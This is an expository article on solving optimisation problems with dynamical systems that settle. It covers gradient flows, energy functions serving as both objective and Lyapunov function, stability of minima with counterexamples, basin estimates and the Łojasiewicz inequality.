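# Solving optimisation problems with dynamical systems that settle: the energy function as objective and Lyapunov function

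## Background: getting an answer from a formula or from a system that settles

An optimisation problem asks for the values of some variables that make a given quantity as small as possible. A computer usually solves one by working through a list of instructions. Another way is to build a system whose variables change by themselves over time, choose the rule of change so that they come to rest at the answer, and then read them off. The system can be a simulation or a physical device such as an electrical circuit.

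*Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea through neuroscience, where it is used to model how a brain recalls a memory, and through machine learning, where some models give low energy to states that resemble real data. The paper also covers unconventional hardware, such as networks of coupled oscillators, which engineers design so that the device's physical energy matches the quantity they want to minimise.

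A system that settles can be pictured as a marble in a bowl of honey. Wherever the marble starts, it slides down without overshooting and stops at the bottom, so its final position shows where the bottom is. The lowest point is the answer, and because the marble's height only ever falls, there is reason to expect it to stop. The function that plays the role of height is called the energy, though it need not be energy in the physical sense.

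### One small problem, solved both ways

The equations 2x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 3 have the matrix form Ax = b, where A = [[2,1],[1,2]] and b = (3,3).

Explicit computation means evaluating a fixed formula from input to output. Here, the inverse of A is A⁻¹ = ⅓[[2,−1],[−1,2]], and multiplying b by it gives A⁻¹b = (1,1). The answer is ready after a fixed number of multiplications and additions.

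The implicit route starts from a guess, such as x = (0,0), and changes it continuously over time at the rate ẋ = b − Ax. The right-hand side is the amount by which the two equations still fall short. At the origin the shortfall is (3,3), so both variables start growing at a rate of 3. As they grow, the shortfall shrinks and the motion slows. The exact motion is x(t) = (1 − e^(−3t))(1,1). Both variables are at 0.95 after one unit of time and 0.998 after two. They approach 1 but never reach it, so the user has to decide when the state is close enough.

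The rule needs only the product Ax, not the inverse of A. The answer is the state x that satisfies the condition b − Ax = 0. Defining an answer by a condition it must satisfy is called implicit computation. For two linear equations, the formula is the better tool. Settling is worth considering when no formula exists, as with most nonlinear problems, or when the physics of a circuit can carry out the motion efficiently.

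The state x is the vector of quantities that change over time, which in the example is the pair (x₁, x₂). The flow is the rule ẋ = f(x) that determines how the state changes, here with f(x) = b − Ax. The path the state takes is a trajectory. An equilibrium is a state where f(x) = 0. Because A has an inverse, (1,1) is the only equilibrium of this system.

### The same rule as a way downhill

The function E(x) = ½xᵀAx − bᵀx = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² − 3x₁ − 3x₂ can be pictured as the altitude at each point in the plane of states. Its gradient ∇E is the vector of the slopes of E in each coordinate. The gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, and its length is the steepness. Here the gradient is Ax − b, so the rule that solved the equations can also be written ẋ = −∇E(x). A system of this form is called a gradient flow. Its state moves in the direction of steepest descent, faster where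 the slope is steeper, and stops where the gradient is zero. In general, an energy is a scalar function (one number for each state) that never increases as the state moves.

The task may come with a function of its own. Someone who wants to solve Ax = b could measure the misfit L(x) = ½‖Ax − b‖², half the sum of the squared shortfalls, which is zero at the answer and positive everywhere else. That is a task loss, a function whose minimisers are the answers wanted. In the simplest designs E and L are the same function. Here they differ but have the same minimiser, and both fall along the trajectory from the origin:

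| Time t | State x | Energy E | Misfit L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | (0.78, 0.78) | −2.85 | 0.45 |
| 1 | (0.95, 0.95) | −2.99 | 0.02 |
| 2 | (0.998, 0.998) | −3.00 | 0.00006 |

The gradient of L is A(Ax − b), so the flow equals −A⁻¹∇L. This makes it a preconditioned gradient flow of L, not the plain gradient flow. The general form is ẋ = −M(x)∇E(x), where M(x) is a symmetric matrix that may depend on the state and is positive definite or semidefinite. A positive definite M can turn the motion away from steepest descent and change its speed, but it cannot make E increase. A semidefinite M can also stop the motion at a state where ∇E is not zero.

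Because of that possibility, it helps to distinguish critical points from equilibria. A critical point is a state where ∇E = 0, so it depends only on the energy. An equilibrium is a state where the flow is zero. For a plain gradient flow, the two are the same.

### Kinds of minimum and kinds of stability

Level ground can be the bottom of a hollow (a minimum), the top of a hill (a maximum) or a mountain pass (a saddle), which rises in some directions and falls in others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of E, describes how the ground curves. In the example, the Hessian equals A at every point, with curvature 3 along the diagonal direction (1,1) and curvature 1 perpendicular to it. Both curvatures are positive, so the ground curves upward in every direction and forms a single bowl, longer in the direction of lower curvature. A Hessian with positive curvature in every direction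 is called positive definite.

At a strict local minimum, the energy is lower than at every other nearby point. The minima of E = x₁² on the plane are not strict, because every point on the line x₁ = 0 has the same energy. At a nondegenerate minimum, the Hessian is positive definite, which is a stronger requirement than strictness. For example, in one variable, E = x⁴ has a strict minimum at zero, but this minimum is degenerate because the second derivative there is zero.

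In the modern definition, given in *The historical development of classical stability concepts* (Leine, 2009), an equilibrium is stable if, for any distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories that start close enough converge to it. Under gradient flow, the bottom of a bowl is asymptotically stable. A point on the floor of the gutter is only stable, because nothing brings the state back after a small push along the floor. A hilltop is also an equilibrium, since a state placed exactly there does not move, but it is unstable because the smallest push sends the state away. A system that has stopped may therefore not have reached a minimum.

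When an energy function has several minima, the starting state determines which one the system settles at. For example, E = ¼(x² − 1)² has minima at −1 and +1 and a local maximum at 0. Its gradient flow, ẋ = x − x³, converges to +1 from any positive starting value and to −1 from any negative one. The set of starting states that lead to a given equilibrium is its basin of attraction. In the 2×2 example, the basin of (1,1) is the whole plane, so the starting state affects only the path.

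### One function, two roles

For the 2×2 example, the formula for x(t) shows that the system settles, so no energy function is needed. With thousands of nonlinear variables, no such formula exists. Mathematicians can still prove stability without solving the equations by using a Lyapunov function, which never increases along trajectories. Checking this property requires only the function's gradient and the rule f(x). In *Computing with Neural Circuits*, Hopfield and Tank saw the same advantage for circuit design, where a minimisation principle lets an engineer understand what a complicated circuit computes without following its dynamics in detail.

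Montanari and colleagues describe a dual role for the energy function E. Its minima correspond to solutions of the task, and it is also a Lyapunov function, so its decrease over time guarantees that the system is stable and converges. They contrast this with standard machine learning, where a trained network is an explicit map from input to output.

An energy function can fill one of its two roles, objective and Lyapunov function, without filling the other. The flow ẋ = −x has the Lyapunov function ½‖x‖² and settles at the origin, but the origin does not solve Ax = b. A flow that circles the point (1,1) at a constant distance never increases ½‖x − (1,1)‖². The only minimum of that function is the right answer, but the state never reaches it. A designer needs an energy function whose minima are the right answers and a flow that descends to them.

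Montanari and colleagues write in their tutorial that strict local minima are asymptotically stable equilibria of the gradient flow, using "strict" to mean that the Hessian is positive definite. The statement is correct under that definition, but a positive definite Hessian is the condition for a nondegenerate minimum. For strict minima in the ordinary sense, the theorem in *Synchronization on Riemannian manifolds* (2019) guarantees stability, and asymptotic stability if the minimiser is also isolated from other critical points.

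### Where the idea comes from

The theory of stability is much older than its use in computing. Leine traces it to Lagrange, who argued in 1788 that a frictionless mechanical system is stable where its potential energy is at a minimum. Lagrange's proof relied on positive second-order terms, the nondegenerate case, and Dirichlet later pointed out that any minimum of the potential energy is enough. In his thesis of 1892, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov replaced mechanical energy with a generalised function that can establish stability for nonlinear equations of any origin. Loria and Panteley (2017), in *Stability, as told by its developers*, record that the thesis appeared in French in 1907, in a translation that Lyapunov revised himself. Western engineers took up the method in earnest only with the control theory of the 1960s. The use of stability in computing took shape in the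 early 1980s. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network of on/off units whose energy falls at every change of state until it reaches a local minimum, and compared such systems to a particle sliding with friction in a well with two low points. Cohen and Grossberg (1983) found a Lyapunov function for a broad class of networks whose units inhibit one another with symmetric strengths, and showed that many of these networks are, in present terms, preconditioned gradient flows. Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, extended the 1982 result to units with continuous outputs, which a circuit of amplifiers, resistors and capacitors can realise, and stated that "E is a Liapunov function for the system". *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*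 attributes a recent revival of interest to the close relationship between these networks and transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

### Fast settling and slow learning

In the 2×2 example, x moves while the parameters A and b stay fixed and determine the shape of the landscape. If the desired answer were (2,−1), starting the system somewhere else would not help, because every trajectory ends at (1,1). Changing b from (3,3) to (3,0) would help, because it tilts the landscape and moves the lowest point to (2,−1). During inference, the state moves over a fixed landscape towards an answer, whereas learning adjusts the parameters so that the low points end up where the answers should be.

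Montanari and colleagues assign the two processes to separate time scales, with the state relaxing quickly and the parameters drifting slowly. The energy is guaranteed to fall along a trajectory while the parameters are constant, but it can rise if they change while the state is still moving, even though each step lowers the energy for the current parameters. When the parameters change slowly enough, the state has effectively settled before the energy function changes noticeably. Cohen and Grossberg had the same concern about networks that develop or learn unpredictably, so they looked for classes of network that settle under every choice of parameters, a property they called absolute stability. Learning could then alter which pattern such a network stores without destroying its ability to store one.

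Hopfield's 1982 simulations show both learning and inference in a small network. For learning, he used a simple rule to set the connection strengths from the patterns he wanted the network to remember. For inference, he held the connections fixed and let the network run from a starting state. With 30 units and five random patterns, about 85% of runs from random starting states ended in an assigned memory, about 10% ended in stable states of no obvious meaning, and the rest ended very near a memory. The mirror image of each pattern, with every unit flipped, also counts as a memory because the rule stores both. He also started the network from damaged copies of the memories. When the starting state differed from the nearest memory in five units or fewer, the network reached that memory more than 90% of the time. When it differed in 12 units, the network did so about 20% of the time. These percentages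 roughly measure the basins of attraction. The boundaries between basins are not sharp because the units update at random moments, so the same ambiguous starting state can lead to different memories on different runs.

Hopfield's storage rule sets the connections directly from the wanted patterns, which works when the resting states are known in advance. When a task specifies the resting values of only some variables, learning requires working out how each parameter affects the resting state. Scellier (2020), in *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics*, developed equilibrium propagation to do this. The method applies to physical systems whose equilibrium minimises an energy, and it obtains the gradient of the task loss for each parameter from information available locally at that parameter.

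## Why minima of the energy are stable equilibria

While the parameters stay fixed, the energy changes only because the state moves. By the chain rule its rate of change is the gradient times the velocity, ∇E(x)·ẋ. Under gradient flow the velocity is −∇E(x), which gives

dE/dt = −‖∇E(x)‖².

The energy falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. In the 2×2 example the gradient at the origin is (−3,−3), so from there the energy initially falls at a rate of 18, then more slowly as the gradient shrinks. Most of the connection between minima and resting states follows from this identity, but the connection has gaps, and some textbooks have overlooked one of them.

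### What the descent identity rules out

The right-hand side is zero only at the critical points of E, which are the equilibria of a gradient flow. Everywhere else, E strictly decreases.

A trajectory cannot run in a loop either, because the energy would have to fall all the way round and still return to its starting value. *From Combinatorics to Geometry* (Sclosa, 2024) notes that the only periodic trajectories are the equilibria. The flow ẋ₁ = −x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ carries every state around the origin in a circle, so it is not a gradient flow for any E. *Gradient Systems*, a set of lecture notes by Rauch, gives a test that does not require finding E first. A smooth flow ẋ = f(x) on a ball, or on the whole space, is a gradient flow if and only if ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ for every pair of variables. The rotation fails because these derivatives are −1 and 1. The flow ẋ = b − Ax passes exactly when the matrix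 A is symmetric, as in the 2×2 example.

The state can take an indirect route even though it never loops. In *A convex function satisfying the Łojasiewicz inequality but failing the gradient conjecture*, Daniilidis, Haddou and Ley construct a smooth bowl-shaped function with a single strict minimum around which the trajectories spiral.

The identity also limits where a trajectory can end up. If the state stays in a bounded region, it must come arbitrarily close, again and again, to at least one point p. EPFL's *Global Dynamics of Gradient Systems* proves that p is a critical point. If the slope at p were not zero, a trajectory starting at p would lose some fixed amount of energy in a short time, and so would every trajectory starting near enough to p. Soon after the state first came that close, its energy would fall below E(p) for good, so it could not come back near p, where the energy is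 about E(p). If the critical points are also isolated, the state converges to one of them. It never gets there in finite time, which is why the 2×2 system only approaches (1,1).

### Two hollows and a pass

None of this singles out minima, since saddles and maxima are critical points too. The difference shows up in a small landscape with two hollows. The energy is

E(x, y) = ¼(x² − 1)² + ½y²,

where x and y are now single coordinates, and its gradient flow is ẋ = x − x³, ẏ = −y. Course slides from Stanford University use the version without y to introduce basins of attraction. The velocity is zero at three points, (−1,0), (0,0) and (1,0). The Hessian is diagonal with entries 3x² − 1 and 1. At (±1,0) it equals diag(2,1), so both points are nondegenerate minima, with energy 0. At the origin it equals diag(−1,1): the ground falls away along the x-axis and rises along the y-axis, so the origin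 is a saddle, with energy ¼.

As in the one-variable version, the sign of x determines where the state settles, and y shrinks to zero in every case. The basin of (1,0) is the half-plane x > 0 and the basin of (−1,0) is the half-plane x < 0. A state that starts exactly on the line x = 0 stays on it and converges to the saddle, so the line belongs to neither basin. More generally, Hirsch, Wu and Chiang showed in *Stability regions of nonlinear autonomous dynamical systems* (1988) that, for a fairly large class of systems, the boundary of a basin consists of the states that flow into the equilibria or closed orbits on that boundary. Here the boundary is the line x = 0, and the saddle is the only equilibrium on it.

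A start just to the right of the line ends at (1,0) but takes a detour.

| Time | State (x, y) | Energy | Slope ‖∇E‖ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.01, 2.00) | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 1 | (0.03, 0.74) | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 2 | (0.07, 0.27) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 4 | (0.48, 0.04) | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 6 | (0.97, 0.00) | 0.001 | 0.06 |

The state first drops towards the saddle, nearly stalls there, and then speeds up again as it moves towards the right-hand minimum. The energy falls throughout, but the slope rises again after the saddle. Stopping the run as soon as the slope fell below 0.25 would therefore give a point near (0.1, 0.2), which is not close to either minimum.

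The line x = 0 has no area, so a starting point picked at random has zero probability of landing on it. Such a set is said to have measure zero. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) says that trajectories generically flow into minima, meaning that every trajectory starting outside a set of measure zero does so. This does not guarantee that a run starting near the line will reach a minimum if it stops early.

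### The barrier argument

The formulas for x and y show why a state near (1,0) stays near it in this example. The usual proof, which follows, needs no such formulas and applies to any strict local minimum x* of a continuous energy.

1. Choose a radius ε small enough that every other point within distance ε of x* has higher energy than x*.
2. Look at the sphere of radius ε around x*. The sphere is closed and bounded and E is continuous, so E has a lowest value m somewhere on it. By step 1, m is greater than E(x*). The sphere is an energy barrier with a height of at least m.
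3. Because E is continuous, there is a smaller distance δ such that every state within δ of x* has energy below m.
4. Start the state within δ. Its energy is below m and never rises. To get further than ε from x*, the state would have to cross the sphere, where the energy is at least m. It therefore never leaves.

This is the definition of stability, with δ depending on ε. In the double well, take the minimum (1,0) and ε = ½. The lowest energy on the circle of radius ½ around it is ⅛, at the points (1, ½) and (1, −½). Every state within 0.3 of the minimum has energy below 0.12, so a state that starts there never gets further than 0.5 from the minimum.

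The proof uses only one fact about the motion, that E never increases. It therefore still holds under preconditioning, but it can fail when a computer runs the flow in finite steps. *Lyapunov stability of the Euler method* (Josz, 2025) gives essentially the same argument for a much wider class of systems, in which E may have corners and the rule may allow several velocities at the same state.

Stability does not guarantee that the system reaches the minimum. A frictionless ball in a bowl obeys ẍ = −∇E(x), whereas gradient flow obeys ẋ = −∇E(x). The ball's equilibrium at the bottom is stable, by the Lagrange–Dirichlet theorem, but a displaced ball swings back and forth forever. A machine that has to deliver an answer needs asymptotic stability, which also requires nearby trajectories to converge to the equilibrium.

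### What convergence requires

In a gradient flow, a minimum x* of the energy is a stable equilibrium if no other critical point lies close to it. Ridenhour and Ridenhour (2016) prove this in *Stability of Equilibria in Modified-Gradient Systems* for populations whose average traits climb a fitness function. With the signs reversed, their proof also applies to descent on an energy.

Let ε be small enough that, within distance ε of x*, x* is the only critical point and every other point has higher energy. By the barrier argument, a state that starts close enough to x* stays within ε of it. Its energy keeps falling and cannot go below E(x*), so the energy approaches some limit c. If c were higher than E(x*), the energy would be below c throughout some small ball around x*, and the state could never enter that ball. The state would stay in the shell between the ball and the sphere of radius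 ε, which contains no critical point, so the slope there would have a positive minimum s. By the descent identity, the energy would then fall at a rate of at least s² forever and eventually drop below E(x*), which is impossible. So c = E(x*). Outside any smaller ball around x*, the energy within ε exceeds E(x*) by at least some positive amount, so the state must converge to x*.

The condition is also necessary. If other critical points lay arbitrarily close to x*, a state starting at one of them would stay there and never converge to x*. If points arbitrarily close to x* had lower energy, a state starting at one of them would have to gain energy to reach x*, which is impossible under a gradient flow. For smooth energies, the asymptotically stable equilibria of a gradient flow are therefore exactly the minima that are isolated as critical points.

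If the Hessian at x* is positive definite, x* is an isolated critical point. Near x*, the gradient is approximately the Hessian times the displacement x − x*, and a positive definite matrix sends no nonzero displacement to zero, so the gradient vanishes only at x*. In the double well, the Hessian at (±1,0) is diag(2,1), so both minima are asymptotically stable. Rauch also notes that a single negative eigenvalue of the Hessian makes the equilibrium unstable.

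When the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero, the Hessian alone does not determine the equilibrium's stability. E = x⁴ has a degenerate minimum at the origin, and the flow ẋ = −4x³ converges to it from every starting point. From x = 1 the solution is 1/√(1 + 8t), which falls to 0.11 at t = 10. E = −x⁴ also has zero second derivative at the origin, but there the equilibrium is unstable. For E = x₁² in two dimensions, each point on the line x₁ = 0 is stable but not asymptotically stable.

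The claim by Montanari and colleagues that strict minima are asymptotically stable therefore depends on their reading of "strict" as a positive definite Hessian.

### A strict minimum that does not attract

Rauch's counterexample is a function of the distance r from the origin of the plane,

E = r²⁸(1 + sin²(1/r)/10).

The energy is positive everywhere except at the origin, so the origin is a strict minimum and the barrier argument makes it stable. But the sine oscillates faster as r shrinks, and once r is below about 0.003 the oscillation outweighs the rise of r²⁸. From there inwards, infinitely many circular ridges and valleys surround the origin. The bottom of each valley is a full circle of equilibria, and a state that starts in a valley stays in it. These circles lie arbitrarily close to the origin, so the origin is not asymptotically stable.

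Ridenhour and Ridenhour build a version with no moats. Their landscape, turned upside down, is a terraced bowl. Circles of radius 1, ½, ¼ and so on consist of critical points, and the surface slopes steadily down from each circle to the next. The energy on each circle is r²/3, so the bowl's overall shape resembles a paraboloid. A state that starts between two circles slides down towards the inner one and stops there, because it cannot cross a circle of equilibria.

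A common mistake is to require an "isolated minimum" and mean only that no other minimum is nearby. This excludes Rauch's moats, whose floors are minima arbitrarily close to the origin, but not the terraced bowl, where the origin is the only minimum. The phrase has to mean that the point is isolated as a critical point. Absil and Kurdyka warn in a footnote to *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems* (2006) that a corollary in Hirsch and Smale's 1974 textbook can be misread on this point. Ridenhour and Ridenhour identify a theorem in a later textbook by Hirsch and co-authors that omits the condition. Sclosa, citing a 2019 note by de la Calle Ysern, also remarks that standard references on stability and minima contain mistakes.

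### Minima that are unstable, and stable points that are not minima

So far the minimum has been strict, but in general neighbouring points may have the same energy. Absil and Kurdyka found that, for an energy with derivatives of every order, being a minimum in this general sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability.

To show that a minimum need not be stable, they use

E(x, y) = g(y)h(y)/(1 + x²), with g(y) = e^(−1/y²) and h(y) = 1 + y² + sin(1/y²),

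and set g(0) = 0 and h(0) = 1. This energy is never negative, and it is zero along the whole x-axis. The origin is therefore a minimum, on the floor of an endless valley. The sine puts ripples into the valley walls. The ripples run parallel to the floor, and they crowd together without limit as y approaches zero. In each ripple there is a height y₁ at which the slope in the y-direction vanishes, whatever the value of x. A state that starts a little above the floor, at a height y₀ > 0, moves up or down the wall until one of these level lines stops it. It cannot cross the line, so it never reaches the floor.

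Meanwhile the factor 1/(1 + x²) tilts the whole wall outwards. The velocity along the valley is

ẋ = 2x g(y)h(y)/(1 + x²)²,

which is positive whenever x and y are. The height y stays above some positive y₁, so the product g(y)h(y) cannot fade to zero, and x grows without limit. This happens for starting points as close to the origin as one likes. The origin is a minimum, and states right next to it leave and never come back.

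The escape is extremely slow. At y = 0.1 the factor g is e^(−100), about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the velocity is smaller than that for any modest x. The example refutes a general theorem, but no device would run long enough for an engineer to see the escape.

A stable equilibrium need not be a minimum, even in one variable. Absil and Kurdyka take E(x) = e^(−1/x²) sin(1/x), with E(0) = 0. This function takes negative values arbitrarily close to zero, so zero is not a minimum. But it also has infinitely many small barriers on either side of zero, and a state that starts between two of them cannot get past either. A state that starts near zero therefore stays near zero, so zero is stable. Rauch sets the similar function x²⁸ sin(1/x) as an exercise, to correct the common belief that an equilibrium that is not a minimum must be unstable because the state can escape downhill. Both functions take lower values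 near the equilibrium, but no continuous path descends to them from it.

### What changes for analytic energies

In all of these functions, the problem occurs at a point where the function is not analytic. A function is real analytic if, near every point, it equals the sum of its Taylor series. Polynomials, exponentials, sines and hyperbolic tangents are analytic, and so are their sums, products and compositions. The function e^(−1/y²) is not analytic at y = 0, because all its derivatives there are zero, which makes its Taylor series zero, while the function is positive everywhere else.

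For an energy that is analytic near x*, Absil and Kurdyka proved that x* is a stable equilibrium of the gradient flow if and only if it is a local minimum. Their proof in one direction rests on the Łojasiewicz inequality, which for analytic functions bounds the slope from below by a power of the height:

‖∇E(x)‖ ≥ c|E(x) − E(x*)|^ρ near x*, with c > 0 and ρ < 1.

Let u be the energy above the minimum. Over each unit of distance travelled, u falls by the slope, which is at least c·u^ρ. Integrating shows that the whole path has length at most u₀^(1−ρ)/(c(1−ρ)), where u₀ is the starting value of u. A state that starts near x* with small enough u₀ therefore stays near x*. In the rippled valley, by contrast, a state travels an infinite distance while losing very little energy. This cannot happen near a minimum of an analytic energy function.

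For the other direction, suppose that x* is a critical point but not a minimum. The inequality implies that every critical point close to x* has the same energy as x*, since a zero slope forces E(x) = E(x*). Now start the state at a nearby point with lower energy. If it stayed near x* for ever, it would have to approach critical points with energy E(x*), so its energy would have to rise, which is impossible. It must therefore leave, and x* is unstable. Criscitiello and Rebjock (2024), in *Gradient flows and the Łojasiewicz inequality, with an application to higher-order criticality*, prove that for analytic functions every critical point that is not a minimum has a path of steepest descent running out of it, which the one-variable counterexamples lack.

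If the energy is analytic, all critical points near a minimum x* have the same energy as x*. If x* is a strict minimum, no other critical point can lie near it. Strict minima are therefore isolated critical points, and they are exactly the asymptotically stable equilibria.

| Property of the equilibrium x* | Energy with derivatives of every order | Real analytic energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive definite Hessian | Asymptotically stable | Asymptotically stable |
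| Minimum and isolated critical point | Equivalent to asymptotically stable | Equivalent to asymptotically stable |
| Strict minimum | Stable, but may not attract | Equivalent to asymptotically stable |
| Minimum | May be unstable | Equivalent to stable |

*Kurdyka-Lojasiewicz-Simon inequality for gradient flows in metric spaces* (2017) extends the equivalence between stability and minimality to flows on spaces where states need not be lists of numbers and only the distance between them is defined. The result assumes an inequality of the same type.

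Most energies that designers write down are analytic, because they combine polynomials with functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. The exceptions are energies with corners. Montanari and colleagues list the rectified linear unit, which is zero for negative inputs and the identity for positive ones, as a possible response of a model neuron, and it has a corner at zero. For energies with corners, strict minima are still stable by Josz's form of the barrier argument as long as the motion never raises E, but the equivalences in the right-hand column need a separate proof.

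Analytic energies can still have minima that do not attract, and symmetry is a frequent cause. Sclosa studies n oscillators that push one another apart, with phases xⱼ and the energy

E = ½|Σⱼ e^(i·xⱼ)|².

The energy is half the squared length of the sum of n arrows of length 1, one pointing in the direction of each phase. It is lowest when the arrows cancel. With four oscillators, two pairs of opposite arrows always cancel, whatever the angle between the pairs, so the minima form a continuous family. By the theorem each minimum is stable, but none is asymptotically stable, because after a small push the system can settle at a slightly different one. Turning all the arrows together changes nothing that matters, so a designer can count such states as one, but the angle between the two pairs is still free. This is harmless if any balanced arrangement will do, but if the angle is meant to store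 information, small disturbances will gradually corrupt it.

### Estimating a basin from the energy

Asymptotic stability guarantees that trajectories starting close enough to an equilibrium converge to it, but it doesn't specify how close. The barrier argument can be extended to give an explicit region of convergence. For any level α, the sublevel set of E is the set of states with energy at most α. A trajectory that starts in this set stays in it because the energy cannot rise, and it cannot move between separate pieces of the set because it is continuous. Suppose the piece containing a strict minimum x* is closed and bounded and contains no other equilibrium. A trajectory that starts in this piece must then approach an equilibrium inside it, and x* is the only one, so the whole piece lies in the basin of x*. Rauch states this as a theorem and suggests raising α step by step to find the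 largest piece for which it holds.

In the double well, the limit is the energy of the saddle, ¼. For 0 < α < ¼, the sublevel set consists of two separate ovals, one around each minimum. At α = ¼ the ovals meet at the origin, and the argument fails because the combined piece contains all three equilibria. All states with x > 0 and energy below ¼ therefore converge to (1,0). They fill a region of area 4/3 that extends from x = 0 to x = 1.41 and from y = −0.71 to y = 0.71. The true basin is the entire half-plane x > 0. The state (1, 2), for example, has energy 2 and so lies outside the estimate, although it goes straight to (1,0). The method never assigns a state to the wrong basin, but it can leave out most of the states in a basin.

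A state does not always go to the nearest minimum, and here the estimate does better than intuition. Ridenhour and Ridenhour give an example which, as an energy, reads

E(x₁, x₂) = 3x₂⁴ − 28x₂³ + 84x₂² − 96x₂ + 10(x₁ − 2)².

The energy function has minima at (2,1) and (2,4), with values −37 and −64, and a saddle at (2,2) with value −32. The saddle is closer to the shallow minimum. The sublevel set at α = −33 has two separate pieces, each containing one minimum and no other equilibrium, so each piece lies in the basin of its minimum. The state (2, 2.3) has energy −33.2, which is below −33, and it lies beyond the saddle from the shallow minimum, in the piece around (2,4). The flow therefore carries it to the deep minimum, 1.7 away, even though the shallow one is only 1.3 away.

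The estimate requires knowing where the other critical points are, or at least that a given piece contains none. A contour plot can show this for two variables but not for thousands, so in large problems a designer can usually certify only a small neighbourhood of a minimum, where the Hessian stays positive definite.

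## Whether the system settles, and how fast

The basin estimates above cover starting states near a minimum whose position the designer already knows. When a system solves a new problem, the minimum is unknown and the starting state is arbitrary. The state might grow without bound, wander without settling, take far too long to settle, or settle at a point that isn't a minimum. Ruling out these outcomes requires stronger assumptions about the energy.

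### Bounded trajectories approach the critical points

LaSalle (1966), in *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability*, proved that for any flow ẋ = f(x) with a Lyapunov function V, every bounded trajectory approaches the largest invariant set within the states where V̇ = 0. This set consists of the states whose whole trajectory, past and future, keeps V̇ = 0. For a gradient flow with V = E, V̇ = 0 only at the critical points of E, so every bounded trajectory approaches the set of critical points.

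The second step matters more for other systems, such as a ball rolling in a bowl with friction, which follows ẍ + γẋ + ∇E(x) = 0. The ball's total energy, ½‖ẋ‖² + E(x), falls at the rate γ‖ẋ‖². This rate is zero whenever the ball is at rest, including at the top of each swing, so a proof that requires a strict decrease everywhere fails. But a ball at rest on a slope starts moving again at once, so its velocity stays zero only at a critical point of E. LaSalle's theorem then shows that the ball approaches the set of critical points.

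How informative the theorem is depends on the choice of Lyapunov function. LaSalle points out that V = 0 is a Lyapunov function for every flow, and that the theorem then gives no information because V is constant everywhere and the theorem rules out no states.

The theorem also assumes that the rule of motion does not change with time. LaSalle's example is a mass on a spring whose friction grows without limit, ẍ + (2 + eᵗ)ẋ + x = 0. One solution is x = 1 + e⁻ᵗ, so the mass can settle at 1 while the spring is still pulling it towards 0, because the friction has become too strong for the spring to overcome. If the friction stays between two fixed positive values, the mass always settles at 0.

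The word "bounded" also rules out states that grow forever. With the energy E = e⁻ˣ in one variable, the gradient flow is ẋ = e⁻ˣ, and from x = 0 the state moves as ln(1 + t). The energy and its slope both fall towards zero, but the state never stops, and the energy has no minimum. After a thousand time units the state has reached 6.9. The loss log(1 + e⁻ˣ), which classifiers use, also falls towards zero without reaching a minimum for a single correctly classified example.

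If the sublevel set at E(x₀) is bounded, the trajectory from x₀ cannot escape to infinity, because it never leaves that set. A designer can make the sublevel sets bounded by adding a term that grows in every direction, but this can change the solution. For example, adding 0.005x² to e⁻ˣ creates a minimum near x = 3.4, whose position depends on the size of the added term as much as on the original problem.

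### A trajectory that circles for ever

A state that approaches the set of critical points must approach a single one if the points are isolated, but if they form a curve, the state could keep sliding along the curve while getting ever closer to it. *Approximation of solutions of parameter-dependent problems by residual neural networks* (2026) also notes that convergence to the set of equilibria does not imply convergence to a particular one.

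The mathematician Haskell Curry described such a case in 1944. He imagined a surface that is zero on a circle and positive elsewhere, with a spiral gully that winds around the circle infinitely often. Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, wrote down an explicit function of this kind, known as a Mexican hat. In polar coordinates, for r < 1, it is

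E(r, θ) = e^(−1/(1−r²)) · [1 − a(r) sin(θ − 1/(1−r²))], with a(r) = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1−r²)⁴),

and it is zero for r ≥ 1. The sine makes the gully. The exponential factor flattens the surface so strongly at r = 1 that all derivatives exist there and equal zero. Absil and colleagues chose a(r) so that one trajectory has a simple formula. A state that starts with θ = 1/(1−r²) keeps to this relation for ever. As r approaches 1, θ grows without limit, so the state goes round and round and comes arbitrarily close to every point of the circle.

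The energy along this path is e^(−θ), so it falls by a factor of e^(2π), about 535, on each turn. Near the circle the speed falls by the same factor, so each turn takes about 535 times as long as the one before. A run of a million time units completes about two turns, and a run ten times longer adds about 130 degrees. This is good enough for a task that needs any state of nearly minimal energy, but if the task reads its answer from the position, the position never settles and the result depends on when the user stops the run.

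### Why a finite path has one end

The Łojasiewicz inequality, ‖∇E(x)‖ ≥ c|E(x) − E(p)|^ρ near a critical point p, with c > 0 and ρ < 1, excludes this behaviour. The bound on path length that it gave near a minimum also settles the question of convergence for any start. Suppose the trajectory keeps returning arbitrarily close to some point p, and let u be the energy above E(p). Since the energy only falls, u decreases to zero. If u reaches zero at some finite time, the energy can fall no further and the state is at rest. Otherwise the earlier bound applies: from any moment t₁ onwards, for as long as it stays near p, the state travels a distance of at most

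u(t₁)^(1−ρ) / (c(1−ρ)).

For any small radius r, there is a time when the state is within r/2 of p and this remaining distance is also below r/2, because the state keeps returning near p and u shrinks to zero. From then on, the state stays within r of p. Since r can be as small as one likes, the state converges to p.

The argument holds even when p is neither isolated nor a minimum. Every analytic energy satisfies the inequality at every critical point, so Łojasiewicz concluded that each trajectory of an analytic gradient flow either converges to a single critical point or goes off to infinity. Absil and colleagues extend the result to any motion whose direction stays within a fixed angle, less than 90 degrees, of steepest descent. In the Mexican hat, the inequality fails at the circle and the path is infinitely long.

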